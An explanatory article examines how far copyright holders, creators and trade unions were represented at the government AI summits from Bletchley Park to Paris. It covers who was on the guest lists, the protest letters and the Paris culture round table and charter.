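# Representation of rights holders in government AI safety summits and forums

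## What are the AI summits, and who are the rights holders?

In September 2023, a British parliamentarian asked the government whether it would invite the creative industries to the international summit on artificial intelligence (AI) it was about to host. The creative industries are the businesses and workers in music, film, television, publishing, news, visual art, games and performance. The minister Paul Scully replied that the summit would focus on the dangers of the most advanced AI and that the guest list would reflect that focus, according to Parallel Parliament's copy of the exchange, *Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

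The meeting took place that November at Bletchley Park in England and was the first of a series. Governments met again in Seoul in 2024, Paris in 2025 and New Delhi in 2026, and Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in June 2027. Ministers and heads of government attend, along with AI companies, academics and civil society (charities, campaign groups and other non-governmental bodies), and the host invites the governments to endorse a joint statement. Rights holders are the people and organisations that own or manage copyright or related rights, such as authors, performers, publishers, record labels and film studios. They have a large stake in how governments and AI companies deal with each other, and their place at the summits has depended heavily on the host.

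### The series so far

Britain confined the first summit to what it called frontier AI. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), a guide for the public, defines this as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced of the day. (A model is the trained program at the core of an AI system.) That standard rises as models improve, so a model that qualified in 2023 would not qualify now. The guide says "AI safety" has no agreed definition, but uses the term to mean preventing and mitigating harms from AI, including economic harms. Under that definition, a songwriter's lost income could count as a safety issue. But the summit covered only the misuse of models, for instance in biological or cyber attacks, and the loss of human control over advanced systems.

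Later hosts gave their summits broader purposes. The table draws on the hosts' own descriptions from the UK government's *About the AI Seoul Summit 2024*, the French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025), the Indian Press Information Bureau's *Seven Chakras of the India–AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) and the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026).

| Place | Dates | Official name | Stated purpose | Approximate attendance |
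|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park | 1–2 November 2023 | AI Safety Summit | Manage the risks of frontier AI | 150 people |
| Seoul | 21–22 May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | 30 countries, the EU and the UN at the ministers' session, plus invited guests |
| Paris | 10–11 February 2025 | AI Action Summit | Wider access to reliable AI, greener AI, effective and inclusive governance | More than 1,000 people |
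| New Delhi | 16–21 February 2026 | India AI Impact Summit 2026 | Turn AI into measurable benefits across economies | 600,000 people, exhibition visitors included |
| Geneva | 21–22 June 2027 | Geneva AI Summit 2027 | "Bridging Innovation and Trust" | Still to come |

The attendance figures measure different things. The UK government planned for around 100 participants at its summit and later reported about 150. The official programme for Seoul, the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), lists delegations but gives no headcount. The leaders met by video on the first day, and only the ministers' session on the second day was in person. The Paris figure comes from *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

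NeGD's *India AI Impact Summit 2026*, a blog post from an Indian government agency, puts attendance at the New Delhi summit at about 600,000. The minister in charge, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said the exhibition had more than 500,000 visitors, according to News On AIR's *India AI Impact Summit 2026 concludes with strong global endorsement* (2026), so most of the 600,000 came for the exhibition. A fairer comparison with Bletchley is the count in the government magazine New India Samachar (2026), which lists more than 20 heads of state, 60 ministers and 500 AI leaders.

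### What a summit can decide

Summit declarations are not binding. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes the latest as a nonbinding agreement, and the text published in the Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) repeatedly describes initiatives as "voluntary". Governments can also decline to sign, as the United States and the United Kingdom did in Paris, where 61 countries and regional blocs signed, by CSIS's count.

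The host has most of the power over each summit. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026), a study of how the meetings work, finds that the host has typically decided who takes part and that each summit's focus has largely followed the host's national priorities. No permanent organisation exists to balance the host's influence. Tech Policy Press' *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* points to the lack of a governing framework and a central secretariat, and criticises the fact that Switzerland's turn as host became certain only during the New Delhi summit. Hosts are now known a little further ahead, with the United Arab Emirates due to follow Switzerland in 2028, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026). But an update to *The Future of the AI Summit Series* still describes informal governance, host-driven agendas and an ad hoc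 secretariat.

No rule entitles an organisation to a place at the summits, and one that is left out has no body to appeal to. An organisation that wins a place has to win it again from the next host. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 10 nations and EU recommit to safe inclusive AI* reports that the governments that signed the Seoul Declaration promised to include a wide range of stakeholders in discussions of AI. However, each later host could decide for itself whom that covered.

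The summits cannot make law, so the main reason to attend is who else is there. On the second day at Bletchley, a smaller group met, made up of leaders from ten countries and the European Union and ten technology companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) names them all. Governments and companies agreed that day to state-led testing of new models before release. In Seoul, 16 technology companies signed a voluntary agreement on safe development, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *Summit Host South Korea Says World Must Cooperate on AI Technology* (2024) reports, and many of them had done what they promised by the time of the Paris summit, according to CSIS. These promises were about safety, but a promise to publish the sources of training data would also be voluntary and would have to come from the same companies, so rights holders have a reason to want to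 be there when governments ask for promises.

Academics and civil society groups have attended several summits, but Tech Policy Press judges that they had only a limited role in shaping agendas and outcomes.

### Why copyright owners have a stake

Developers copy enormous collections of text, images, music and video to train AI models. Copyright is essentially the right to control copying, so a developer who copies a protected work needs the owner's permission unless the law provides an exception. Much of the dispute between the creative industries and AI companies is about whether an exception applies or should apply. Westminster Brief's *Creative Copyright* reproduces a House of Commons exchange in which a member said that generative AI had scraped and reproduced books by Daisy May Johnson, a children's author in York, without her permission.

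Rights holders also object to what AI models produce. A model trained on thousands of songs can cheaply generate new ones that compete with the originals for listeners and commissions. Models can also imitate a particular singer or actor. Copyright often does little to prevent this, because in many countries it protects a recording or a script but not a voice or manner of performing. Performers may have to rely on other laws, such as rights over the use of their name and likeness, which vary a lot between countries.

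Four terms recur in these arguments, and an invented example shows how they are related. A songwriter has written forty songs and assigned the copyright to a music publisher, which collects the income and passes 70 per cent of it to the songwriter. An AI developer wants to use the words and music of all forty to train a model that writes songs.

Suppose first that the law requires permission. The developer must get a licence, a contract allowing the use on agreed terms. If the price is £100 a song, the developer pays £4,000, the songwriter receives £2,800 and the publisher keeps £1,200. The publisher could also refuse to license the songs at any price.

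A text and data mining exception lets people copy works for computer analysis without the owner's permission. If the law contains one that covers commercial AI training, the developer can copy the forty songs without paying. The British government once planned an exception this broad, for mining "for any purpose", but began to reconsider it after creative professionals objected, as the member of Parliament Mims Davies explained to constituents.

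An opt-out is a compromise between these positions. The developer may copy the songs unless the owner has reserved them, for example with a notice that web-crawling software can read. If the publisher reserves thirty-five songs and overlooks five, it can still charge £3,500 for the thirty-five, but the developer can copy the other five for free. The developer no longer has to ask permission, so the publisher has to object in the right form and in time. Lyrics also circulate on websites that the publisher does not run, where it cannot post a notice. The songwriter may have no say, because she assigned her copyright to the publisher, which now decides whether to reserve the songs.

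Input transparency means developers disclose which works and sources they used to train a model. It doesn't earn the songwriter anything directly, but without it the publisher has trouble finding out whether the developer copied the songs, let alone respected the reservation. The publisher would learn almost nothing from a description like "publicly available web pages", but could use a list of websites or titles to check.

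### Who counts as a rights holder

The term "rights holders" covers groups whose interests only partly overlap. Less than three weeks after the Bletchley summit, the British culture secretary, Lucy Frazer, held a roundtable on AI. The guests named in IFACCA's *Culture Secretary and creative industries to discuss AI* (2023) give some idea of the range. Warner Music and the picture agency Getty Images have catalogues to license, the Publishers' Association is a trade body for such companies, and the Creators' Rights Alliance represents the individuals who make the work.

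Copyright normally starts with the individual creators who write, compose, draw or take photographs, though in Britain an employer ordinarily owns what its staff create on the job. Performers have related rights, which protect a singer's recorded performance separately from the song. Publishers, record labels, studios and picture agencies build up catalogues by buying rights or employing creators. Collecting societies license the works of many rights holders together and share out the money, so a user can deal with one office instead of thousands of composers.

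Companies and creators agree that AI developers should pay, but their interests can soon diverge. A label that licenses its catalogue for training earns a fee, while the resulting system may later take work from the musicians in that catalogue. How much of the fee those musicians receive depends on contracts they may have signed decades ago.

Trade unions are a different case because only some of their members, such as actors and scriptwriters, hold rights. Many others, including camera assistants, stage technicians and staff journalists, own no copyright. A licensing scheme could work perfectly and still do nothing for a camera assistant if studios stop shooting on location. Governments do not always distinguish between protecting copyright and protecting jobs. Parallel Parliament's *Arts* (2025) shows that in February 2025 the British minister Chris Bryant answered a question about illustrators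 by promising to support rights holders in keeping control of their work and receiving fair payment. A separate record, also titled *Arts* (2025), shows that three weeks later he was asked about creative workers whose job opportunities AI might reduce, and replied that the government's consultation on AI and copyright had addressed "all these matters". A copyright consultation was an obvious place to consider the illustrators' concerns, but it is much less obvious what it could offer workers who own no copyright.

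Human-rights writing uses "rights-holder", usually with a hyphen, to mean any person whose rights a government or company may affect. This sense is much wider and unrelated to copyright. If a faulty AI system refuses someone a welfare payment, that person is a rights-holder in this sense, even if they have never owned a copyright. Calls for summits to include "rights-holders" may therefore have nothing to do with the creative industries.

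### Five degrees of representation

The claim that creators "were represented" at a summit can mean very little or a great deal, so it is useful to distinguish five degrees of representation.

The weakest form is *being consulted beforehand*, because organisers need not act on what they hear. Before the Bletchley summit, the British government held four official workshops with partners such as the Royal Society and the trade body techUK, and said the results would feed into its planning. France went further, with more than 800 people in contact groups that met regularly from the summer of 2024.

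*Speaking at a side event* puts a group on a public programme, but outside the sessions where governments negotiate or agree the text. Paris had more than a hundred such events on the closing day alone, and a weekend of public events on culture and AI before the summit opened. According to CSIS, industry and investors did business while everybody else seemed to be having "an entirely separate, although very lively, summit".

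*Attending the main sessions* means having a place inside the summit itself, where some sessions are more restricted than others. The French programme put artists and journalists in the forum on the first day in Paris and reserved the plenary on the second day for heads of state and government.

*Shaping the agenda* means getting a subject onto the programme or changing how the organisers frame it. This needs separate evidence, because a topic's presence on a programme does not show who put it there. At Seoul, the official programme listed effects on the labour market, and Asharq Al-Awsat reported that the second day's discussions included job security and copyright. Rights holders may have influenced this choice of topics, but it is just as possible that a minister raised these subjects unprompted.

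*Influencing the agreed text* is the strongest degree and the hardest to prove, because proof requires a draft, a request and a matching change in the wording. Drafts seldom become public, but one of the New Delhi declaration did. On 10 February 2026, six days before the summit opened, officials in Brussels sent the EU's member governments a revised draft, the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026). Apart from the list of endorsing countries, the final version differs from it in little more than spelling and grammar. Fortune reports that the declaration came out on the Saturday, a day later than expected, but whatever caused the delay barely changed the wording. It was therefore probably too late to add a sentence on copyright by the time the summit opened.

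A group can reach one degree of representation without first reaching those below it. A publishers' association could persuade its own ministry to ask for a phrase in the summit text without ever attending, and a famous singer could address the main session after governments had already settled that text.

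## Why were creative industries and unions left out of Bletchley Park?

On 22 September 2023, Paul Scully answered parliamentary question 199545, on whether the government would invite the creative industries. The minister said that the guest list would follow the theme of frontier risk, and that the government was dealing with wider AI risks elsewhere, including risks to the creative industries. It was doing so through the Creative Industries Sector Vision, a growth plan for these businesses, and through the Intellectual Property Office (IPO), the agency responsible for copyright. As Parallel Parliament records, he wanted the IPO's work to support AI innovation "without critically undermining value for rights holders". Scully therefore accepted that AI posed risks to creators, but didn't want to discuss them at Bletchley Park.

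Two months earlier, a parliamentarian had asked whether the science secretary would discuss with other governments at the summit the use of unlicensed data to train AI. Scully replied on 20 July that decisions on the agenda were continuing. He answered the point about data by citing domestic policy, including an IPO strategy against infringement, according to Parallel Parliament. That strategy is mainly about counterfeiting and piracy, so it was an odd answer to a question about training AI.

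In early September the government published five objectives for the summit: a shared understanding of frontier risks, a process for international collaboration, safety measures for individual organisations, joint research, and a showcase of what safe AI could do. On 6 September the trade publication World IP Review noted that the objectives did not specifically mention intellectual property or protection for creators, under a headline calling the omission "a shame". Question 199545 followed on 14 September.

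### From a wide definition to a narrow summit

The UK government's guide to the summit defines AI safety broadly enough to include economic harm to a single person, then narrows the summit in a few steps to a small meeting about two kinds of risk.

The guide first separates the harms most likely to appear in the most capable models, including misuse and loss of control, from all others. It treats these harms as urgent because much more powerful models might arrive soon, and even their developers found it hard to predict what they would be able to do. The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, made a similar argument in a speech on 26 October. Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded 'missed opportunity'* reports him saying that nobody needed to lose sleep over existential risks yet, but that the consequences would be "incredibly serious" if they materialised.

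This first step was enough to exclude most of what creators complained about, because the harm they described hardly depends on how capable a model is. A modest music generator trained on unlicensed songs can take work from a songwriter just as a frontier model can. Matt Clifford, who represented Sunak in preparing the summit, explained his idea of safety to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee on 8 November (*Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, 2023). He meant two things by it: what powerful systems can do and who has access to them, and whether their actions match what the user intended. The harm to creators doesn't require anything to go wrong. A film composer is afraid of a system that produces passable film music on request, which is exactly what its user intended.

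The guide then argues that existing international and domestic processes could best deal with the remaining harms, including misinformation, bias, discrimination and "mass automation", meaning software that does people's work faster and more cheaply. It says the summit should avoid duplicating those processes. The international ones it lists are those at the OECD, the Global Partnership on AI and the Council of Europe, along with the G7's Hiroshima AI Process. At home, the government relied on its white paper on AI regulation, on which it had already consulted the public. The guide therefore leaves employment to other processes. It doesn't mention copyright, and only Scully's answers show where the government meant to handle it.

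The record of the other processes gives this argument mixed support. The Hiroshima process did touch on copyright. Under its voluntary code of conduct, which the G7 published two days before the summit, AI developers should protect intellectual property in the data they use. The British white paper was a weaker place to send rights holders. PRS for Music, a collecting society for songwriters, composers and music publishers, told Parliament in its *written evidence (LLM0071)* that it was "struck by the exclusion of 'content producers'" from that document. The IPO's talks between AI developers and the creative industries ended in February 2024 without even a voluntary code, according to the CMS Committee's *AI Regulation White Paper Consultation Government Response* (2024). Scully couldn't have known in September that the talks would end this way, but they had not yet produced anything when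 he referred creators to them.

Finally, the guide limits the summit to around 100 participants, arguing that a productive discussion had to be small and focused. It says the government wanted people "who have already done thinking in this area". This criterion was based on expertise, so a union whose members might lose their jobs to AI would not meet it unless the union had also studied frontier models. Time was also short. Clifford told the committee that he had arrived in the department only ten weeks earlier, and that in the summer the team would have been happy just to get AI safety onto the international agenda.

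The organisers did not keep strictly to this scope. Although the guide had left bias and discrimination to other forums, Clifford said the first day included discussions of how AI might harm society as people adopted it, including through bias, misinformation and election interference. Government researchers demonstrated a model that gave less ambitious advice when the user seemed to be working class. Clifford was happy to call bias a safety risk. He also told the committee that governments still disagreed about whether "unequal economic impact" was a safety issue, which is probably the closest he came to the concerns of unions and creators. The hosts could evidently make room for a present-day harm such as bias when they thought it important enough, but Clifford's account does not show them doing the same for copyright.

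### Who was on the guest list

The government's idea of who should attend changed during the preparations. In July, answering a question about civil society, Scully described the guests as key countries, technology companies and researchers (Parallel Parliament). By 26 October he was looking forward to welcoming civil society too (Parallel Parliament), but a question about the creative industries had received what amounted to a no.

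The UK government's list of confirmed guests, last updated on the day before the summit, has 120 entries apart from the British hosts.

| Category | Entries | Who they were |
|---|---|---|
| Academia and civil society | 46 | Universities, research institutes, think tanks, foundations and campaign groups |
| Industry | 40 | Mostly AI developers, with chip makers, software and defence companies, and two technology trade bodies |
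| Visiting governments | 27 | Countries on every inhabited continent, including the United States and China |
| Multilateral organisations | 7 | Council of Europe, European Commission, Global Partnership on AI, International Telecommunication Union, OECD, UNESCO, United Nations |

None of the 120 participants is a trade union or an association of authors, performers, publishers, record labels or film studios. The government had no general objection to trade associations, since it invited techUK, which represents British technology companies, and the Frontier Model Forum, which several leading AI developers had founded a few months before. A publishers' association would have been the same kind of organisation, representing a different industry.

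At least 17 of the academic and civil-society entries are universities or university centres. Others, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute, the AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League, study the harms of AI already in use. These groups could speak about workers and artists, perhaps well, but workers and artists do not elect the groups' leaders or decide what the groups ask for, as members of a union or a society of authors can.

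Sony is the closest to an exception, since it owns one of the three major record companies and a Hollywood studio. But it also makes electronics and does its own AI research, and the list doesn't name the division or person it sent, so its presence is poor evidence that anyone spoke for rights holders. Tencent, also on the list, has a large entertainment business, but few musicians would consider it their representative. The government knew how to reach Sony's music business, since the head of Sony Music UK was among the guests at the culture secretary's separate roundtable on 20 November, according to Music Week's *UK major label CEOs to discuss impact of AI on music*.

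Getty Images also attended that roundtable. At the time, it was suing Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, in London over the alleged copying of its photographs. Stability AI was on the guest list for Bletchley Park and Getty was not, which was consistent with the government's test because only Stability AI built models. As a result, Stability AI could talk to 27 visiting governments about AI, while Getty had to wait for a meeting with the British culture secretary.

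Among the international bodies on the participant list, UNESCO has culture in its remit. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the UN agency for copyright and patents, has no entry of its own, and neither does the International Labour Organization (ILO), where unions and employers sit alongside governments. The entry for the United Nations might have covered both, but the organisers were willing to list UN agencies individually, since the International Telecommunication Union has its own entry.

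### What it meant to be consulted

The UK government presented preparatory events as the way for people who would not be at the summit to contribute. By its own count there were 24, with hundreds of participants, and ministers attended most of them. Its summary of these events runs to several pages and has one remark about creative jobs and one about intellectual property.

The remark about jobs mentions concern among the public and in some sectors, "such as the creative industries", that AI "even safely deployed" could affect employment. This wording treats job losses as a result of AI working as it should, and so not as a safety problem, though the government's definition of safety was wider. The remark about intellectual property is half a sentence. Participants acknowledged a need for clearer rules on the data that developers use for training, "while ensuring that privacy and IP rights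 are protected". It doesn't specify whether protection should mean permission, payment, an opt-out or disclosure, which rights holders and developers were arguing about.

It is impossible to tell how many people made either remark. According to the summary, a point could come from many participants or just one, nobody had to provide evidence, and the organisers did not check whether participants agreed with each other. The summary also could not include every view, so even if a dozen speakers had called for mandatory licensing at these events, it might not mention this.

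At least one body representing rights holders took part before the summit. Music Week reports that Jo Twist, chief executive of the record labels' association BPI, attended a business roundtable. She also tried to argue for music in the government's own terms. In an article for The House Magazine, which circulates in Parliament, she quoted the guide's warning that AI could "undermine our values" and wrote that it applied just as readily to the music industry. The labels were therefore consulted beforehand, the weakest of the five degrees of representation. According to the summary, the participants' views helped shape the discussions at Bletchley Park, but no change in the programme can be traced to the BPI.

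Some participants at the official events wanted a wider summit. The British Academy, the national academy for the humanities and social sciences, held one of the four official workshops on 12 October. Its report, *Possibilities of AI for the public good* (2023), argues that policymakers should consider near-term and medium-term risks alongside long-term ones. It warns that focusing on speculative dangers could weaken public confidence that present ones were being addressed. The government may have taken this concern into account, given the sessions on bias. However, its summary of the preparatory events lists bias, disinformation, and cyber and biological threats among the subjects the new AI Safety Institute would study, but not jobs or intellectual property.

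Creators also met officials and researchers in other settings around the summit. As it approached, the Institute for the Future of Work invited film directors, actors, podcasters and architects to a roundtable on automation, which it describes in *AI and the UK Creative Industries*. One of its partners, the Alan Turing Institute, co-hosted an official workshop and attended the summit at Bletchley Park, so it may have passed on some of what the actors said. During the summit, technology companies and others ran a parallel programme called the AI Fringe. In December the culture minister John Whittingdale said that ministers and officials from his department had attended it and talked to people from the creative industries about intellectual property and research in the arts, according to Parallel Parliament. He was answering a question about the arts sector, and he described the summit and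 these conversations as separate events. The creative industries had access to the culture department, but the science department ran the summit.

### The protests

On 30 October, two days before the summit opened, more than 100 organisations, academics and campaigners sent Sunak an open letter calling the summit "a missed opportunity". Three groups coordinated it: the Trades Union Congress (TUC), a federation of 48 British unions with 5.5 million members; Connected by Data, which campaigns for communities to have a say over data and AI; and Open Rights Group, which campaigns on privacy and free expression online. In the full text, which the TUC published that day, the signatories complained that the summit had "marginalised" the communities and workers most affected by AI, and that it concentrated on remote risks from systems built by the same companies that were trying to shape the rules.

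The letter gives examples of harm that was already happening, including dismissal by algorithm, unfair profiling of loan applicants, biometric surveillance and predictive policing. It mentions artists in one sentence, which says that they and small businesses "are being squeezed out" as large technology companies gain power. The words "copyright" and "training data" do not appear. The signatories' main demand was that the people most exposed to harm have "a powerful say and equal seat at the table", both at the summit and in the work that followed. They did not name a union or creators' body that should be invited, and they did not propose any wording for the declaration.

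Many trade unions and federations signed the letter, including the American federation AFL-CIO, the European Trade Union Confederation and the International Trade Union Confederation. Computer Weekly lists Unite, Unison, the National Union of Journalists and Prospect among the British signatories. The last two have ties to the creative industries, since journalists write the news articles that AI developers copy, and Prospect includes Bectu, the union for film, television and theatre crews.

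Two of the letter's signatories, the AI Now Institute and Mozilla, had places at the summit (the guest list names the Mozilla Foundation), which makes it hard to dismiss the letter as a complaint by people who had missed out. According to Cantwell-Corn, in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"*, the three coordinating groups were to speak at an AI and Society Forum in London on the eve of the summit.

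The music industry made a separate and more specific case. On 31 October Tom Kiehl, the interim chief executive of UK Music, which represents musicians, labels, publishers and collecting societies, wrote to Sunak. City AM's *Rishi Sunak urged to use AI safety summit* reports that Kiehl wanted the summit to address the threat AI posed to his members' livelihoods. *UK Music Chief urges Rishi Sunak to introduce AI protection for creatives* (Buckle, 2023) sets out the two principles he asked for, both in the UK and internationally. The first was consent. Developers would always need permission to train on music, including for copying they had already done. The second was transparency. Developers would have to keep an auditable record of the music they used before a model could generate anything, because this was the only point at which anyone could document it properly. They would also have to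 label AI-produced music.

Input transparency would have suited Bletchley Park better than the other issues, since several of the companies concerned were already going to make voluntary promises there. But Kiehl's letter came the day before the summit began, too late for the summit to take it up.

On 1 November Caroline Dinenage, who chaired the House of Commons Culture, Media and Sport Committee, added her own appeal, according to the UK Parliament's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). In August her committee had told the government to abandon its plan to let developers train on music, literature and art without paying. *Call for creative industries AI protection* (Mann, 2023) quotes her statement, in which she called the summit a "golden opportunity" for the government to show it was on the side of creative people. She wanted the government to regain the trust of the arts after "past missteps"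 through a copyright regime with proper protection from AI. Her request was to the British government about British policy, so ministers could have met it with a speech that week, without inviting anyone else or seeking another country's agreement.

Only the open letter clearly asked for a seat at the summit, although these appeals are often grouped together as a demand for one. UK Music wanted its subject on the agenda, and Dinenage wanted a signal to the industry at home. All of them arrived between 30 October and 1 November, when the guest list was complete. Letters at that stage could attract publicity and perhaps influence later summits. Anyone who hoped to change the Bletchley programme needed to act in July or August, and the clearest public sign that someone tried is the July question about unlicensed data.

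### The government's defence

Clifford and Emran Mian, the senior official in charge of digital technologies, answered the criticism when they gave evidence to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee on 8 November. When the MP Dawn Butler said that some organisations had felt left out, Mian replied that the press had exaggerated a split between campaigners worried about present-day risks and companies worried about existential ones. He said that having civil society at the summit had been "really important" and that the published list included groups with both kinds of concern. He added that the department had tried to bring in expertise from a wide range of places when choosing guests, according to the committee's transcript.

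Mian was right about the groups he had in mind, since the Algorithmic Justice League and the AI Now Institute are not known for an interest in rogue superintelligence. But his reply did not address the TUC's complaint. Kate Bell, the TUC's assistant general secretary, had objected that unions and wider civil society lacked "proper representation", and the list included campaigners with and without that interest but no union. A university expert on labour markets can tell ministers how many jobs AI might replace, but a union can also tell them what its members would accept in return and whether they would strike over it.

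The government chose people for what they knew about frontier AI, whereas the open letter called for places for people because of how AI might affect them. The government was not entirely consistent, because it was also willing to invite a guest for a dissenting view it wanted to hear. It invited Mistral, a young French company, to the smaller meeting on the second day partly because Mistral favoured releasing models openly, which made it "an important voice to have at the table", in Clifford's words.

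The MPs' committee session on 8 November ran to more than 100 numbered questions, on subjects from Chinese participation to deepfakes and machine sentience, but no one brought up copyright, the creative industries or trade unions. The committee's main worry was that the government had no plans for an AI law. Parliament left creators' concerns mostly to a different committee.

### What changed in Seoul

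Clifford told the committee that South Korea and France had agreed to host the next two meetings as AI safety summits but would decide the scope themselves. South Korea widened the agenda in May 2024, and job security and copyright both came up in the discussions. Less than seven months earlier, the British guide had left mass automation to other forums and had not mentioned copyright.

Access changed much less than the topics did, because everyone outside the official delegations still needed an invitation. The Seoul Declaration promised to include a wide range of stakeholders, which addressed the open letter's general complaint about exclusion. But this promise was much weaker than the "equal seat" the signatories had asked for, and it gave no particular union or creators' body a right to attend. The technology companies' voluntary promises in Seoul were again about safety, and UK Music's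 request for a record of training data was still left to national governments.

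## What did rights holders gain at the Paris summit of 2025?

France organised the Paris summit around five themes, including "Innovation and Culture". The *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* said the summit should reassert the importance of respecting copyright and paying for creative work, and called this "a key focus". Fifteen months earlier, the British government had kept copyright off the programme of the Bletchley Park summit.

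The theme covered much more than copyright, including the spread of AI through businesses, data infrastructure, smaller languages and reliable news. The organisers gathered the views of more than 150 organisations in 20 countries while preparing it, and the cultural and media sectors took part in some of the events leading up to the summit. This amounted to prior consultation, and French rights holders wanted much more.

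### The campaign before the summit

The Élysée, the French president's office, ran the summit, while the culture ministry coordinated its cultural side. Szczepanski (2024), in *Culture relegated at the IA summit*, reported that by December 2024 there were strong tensions between the Élysée and both the ministry and the creative sector, because President Emmanuel Macron had promised culture a leading role and had not delivered it. The Élysée replied that culture would be "at the heart" of the summit.

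The creative sector wanted a place at the summit itself, not only at the events around it. It also wanted France and the other governments to commit to recognising creators' rights and helping to protect them from AI developers, especially when developers trained on their works. Six French bodies, most of them collecting societies, published a joint appeal, SGDL's *Sommet de l'intelligence artificielle*. They welcomed the summit, said they did not want a sterile fight between AI and culture, called training on their work without consent unacceptable, and complained that developers paid them nothing for it. But they asked the participants only for balanced and concrete thinking, and proposed no wording that governments could have put in the declaration.

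The organisers had planned a more definite commitment, a charter on copyright. Six days before the summit, Szczepanski (2025) reported in *Culture at the IA summit* that they had dropped it, leaving only a very short round table with a vague title and no announced speakers. One of Macron's advisers considered copyright too "Franco-French" a subject. This was a strange objection, since the dispute had already reached the courts in London and the United States, though a host does need subjects that other governments care about. The culture minister, Rachida Dati, publicly contradicted the adviser four days later. In a speech published by the Ministère de la Culture, she said respect for copyright was "not a Franco-French debate" and pointed out that creators as far away as Hollywood were making the same case.

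### Culture in the programme

Dati gave that speech at the opening of a free cultural weekend on 8 and 9 February. The weekend was her initiative, and Macron had approved it, according to L'Œil de la Photographie's *Un grand week-end culturel consacré à l'IA*. The programme in the Ministère de la Culture's *Madame Rachida Dati, ministre de la Culture, annonce le week-end culturel* was mostly about what artists and museums could do with AI. On Saturday, visitors to the national library could chat with simulations of King François I and the novelist Marguerite Duras, take their children to a workshop on myths and heroes, and watch films made with AI in the evening. Sunday's programme was an exhibition at the Conciergerie. Authors' societies spoke about authorisation, payment and transparency at the opening round table, according to the Ministère de la Culture's *Culture et IA*, but this was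 a side event for members of the public with free tickets.

The ministry supported rights holders but also had other interests. In the same speech, Dati called AI an unprecedented opportunity for culture and said the country's public collections were essential for training AI systems that reflect French culture and language. The national library and the broadcasting archive had already joined a consortium for this purpose. She wanted guidelines on payment for works still in copyright and announced a national consultation on an ethical market for them.

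During the summit proper, Dati's diary, published by the Ministère de la Culture, listed one event from the main programme, Macron's speech at the Grand Palais on 10 February, and three side events. She was to launch HeritageWatch.AI, an initiative to protect cultural heritage, attend an evening event at the foreign ministry, and open a discussion on how to value journalists' work in the age of generative AI, which mattered directly to news publishers. For 11 February, the diary lists the journalism discussion, questions in the National Assembly and a meeting with film-industry bodies, but not the leaders' plenary held that day.

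Creators reached the main programme on the morning of 10 February, with a round table called "Creating a Virtuous Circle between AI, Creation & Information". Dati had promised that it would bring together heads of state, technology companies, researchers, artists and the media "at the highest level". The Ministère de la Culture's *Sommet pour l'action sur l'intelligence artificielle* names five speakers:

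- Alar Karis, the president of Estonia
- Jane Ginsburg, a copyright scholar at Columbia University
- Andrejs Vasiļjevs, a co-founder of the translation-technology company Tilde
- Nabil Ayouch, a film director
- Pierre Louette, the head of the newspaper group Les Echos–Le Parisien

Szczepanski (2025) reported in *AI Summit* that the organisers had confirmed only Karis, Ginsburg and Ayouch by the end of the previous week, and that Louette joined the night before. Louette was also president of an alliance of French news publishers, so he was the only speaker who clearly represented other rights holders. None of the five came from a collecting society or a union. Szczepanski later complained that the round table took place without the developers. That is slightly unfair to Tilde, which builds translation systems, but rights holders were not campaigning for a commitment from Tilde.

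Participants still discussed copyright seriously, though they were not there to make decisions. Ginsburg argued that developers who pay for some content can't also claim a right to use other works for free. The ministry's summary describes copyright as central to paying artists. It also says that people shouldn't regard AI as a threat, and that the session was meant to build a shared understanding rather than take a purely regulatory approach.

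The round table still counts as attendance at the main sessions, and arguably as influence on the agenda. The sector had demanded a place in the main programme, with the culture ministry's backing, and got one after a public row. That is better evidence of influence than anything from Bletchley Park or Seoul, though the ministry may have been mainly responsible. The same campaign failed to save the official charter. Macron showed little enthusiasm, twice declining to discuss copyright in a television interview on the eve of the summit, according to *Copyright : IA Summit falls short of existing international agreements* (Szczepanski, 2025). An alliance of artists' and authors' unions instead supported a counter-summit at a nearby theatre, as it announced in *Nous soutenons le contre-sommet de l'IA* (Intersyndicale artistes-auteur·ices, 2025).

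### The charter of the 38 organisations

On 7 February, with the official charter gone, 38 organisations published their own, the *International charter on 'Culture and Innovation'* (Society of Audiovisual Authors, 2025). No government or AI company signed it, so it committed only organisations that already agreed with it and not the people whose behaviour rights holders wanted to change, as the official charter might have done. The charter is easy to mistake for a product of the summit because it has the summit's name at the top and its title is the official theme with the two nouns swapped. Publishers Weekly, an American trade magazine, also reported that the signatories had released it "as part of" the summit.

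The signatories describe themselves in the document, and they can be sorted roughly as follows.

| Type of organisation | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Publishers of books, news, magazines and journals | 7 | International Publishers Association, News Media Europe |
| Record labels and music publishers | 4 | IFPI, ICMP |
| Film, television, video and cinema businesses | 8 | FIAPF (film producers), UNIC (cinemas) |
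| Federations of collecting societies | 7 | CISAC (authors), SCAPR (performers) |
| Organisations of creators, performers and media workers, including unions | 12 | European Writers' Council, International Federation of Musicians |

Half of them represent businesses. More than half are European, which slightly supports the Élysée adviser's view, but CISAC alone has member societies in 116 countries.

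The signatories set out five principles. Developers must respect copyright by "diligently seeking and respecting the express wishes of rightsholders", and must be fully transparent towards rights holders about the works they train on. They should be encouraged to negotiate licences, and they should pay fairly for what they use. Developers who ignore these principles should face effective sanctions. *Plus que des mots, des actes* (2025), a statement from the French record labels' association SNEP issued with the charter, reduces the five principles to three demands from the sector: transparency, authorisation and remuneration.

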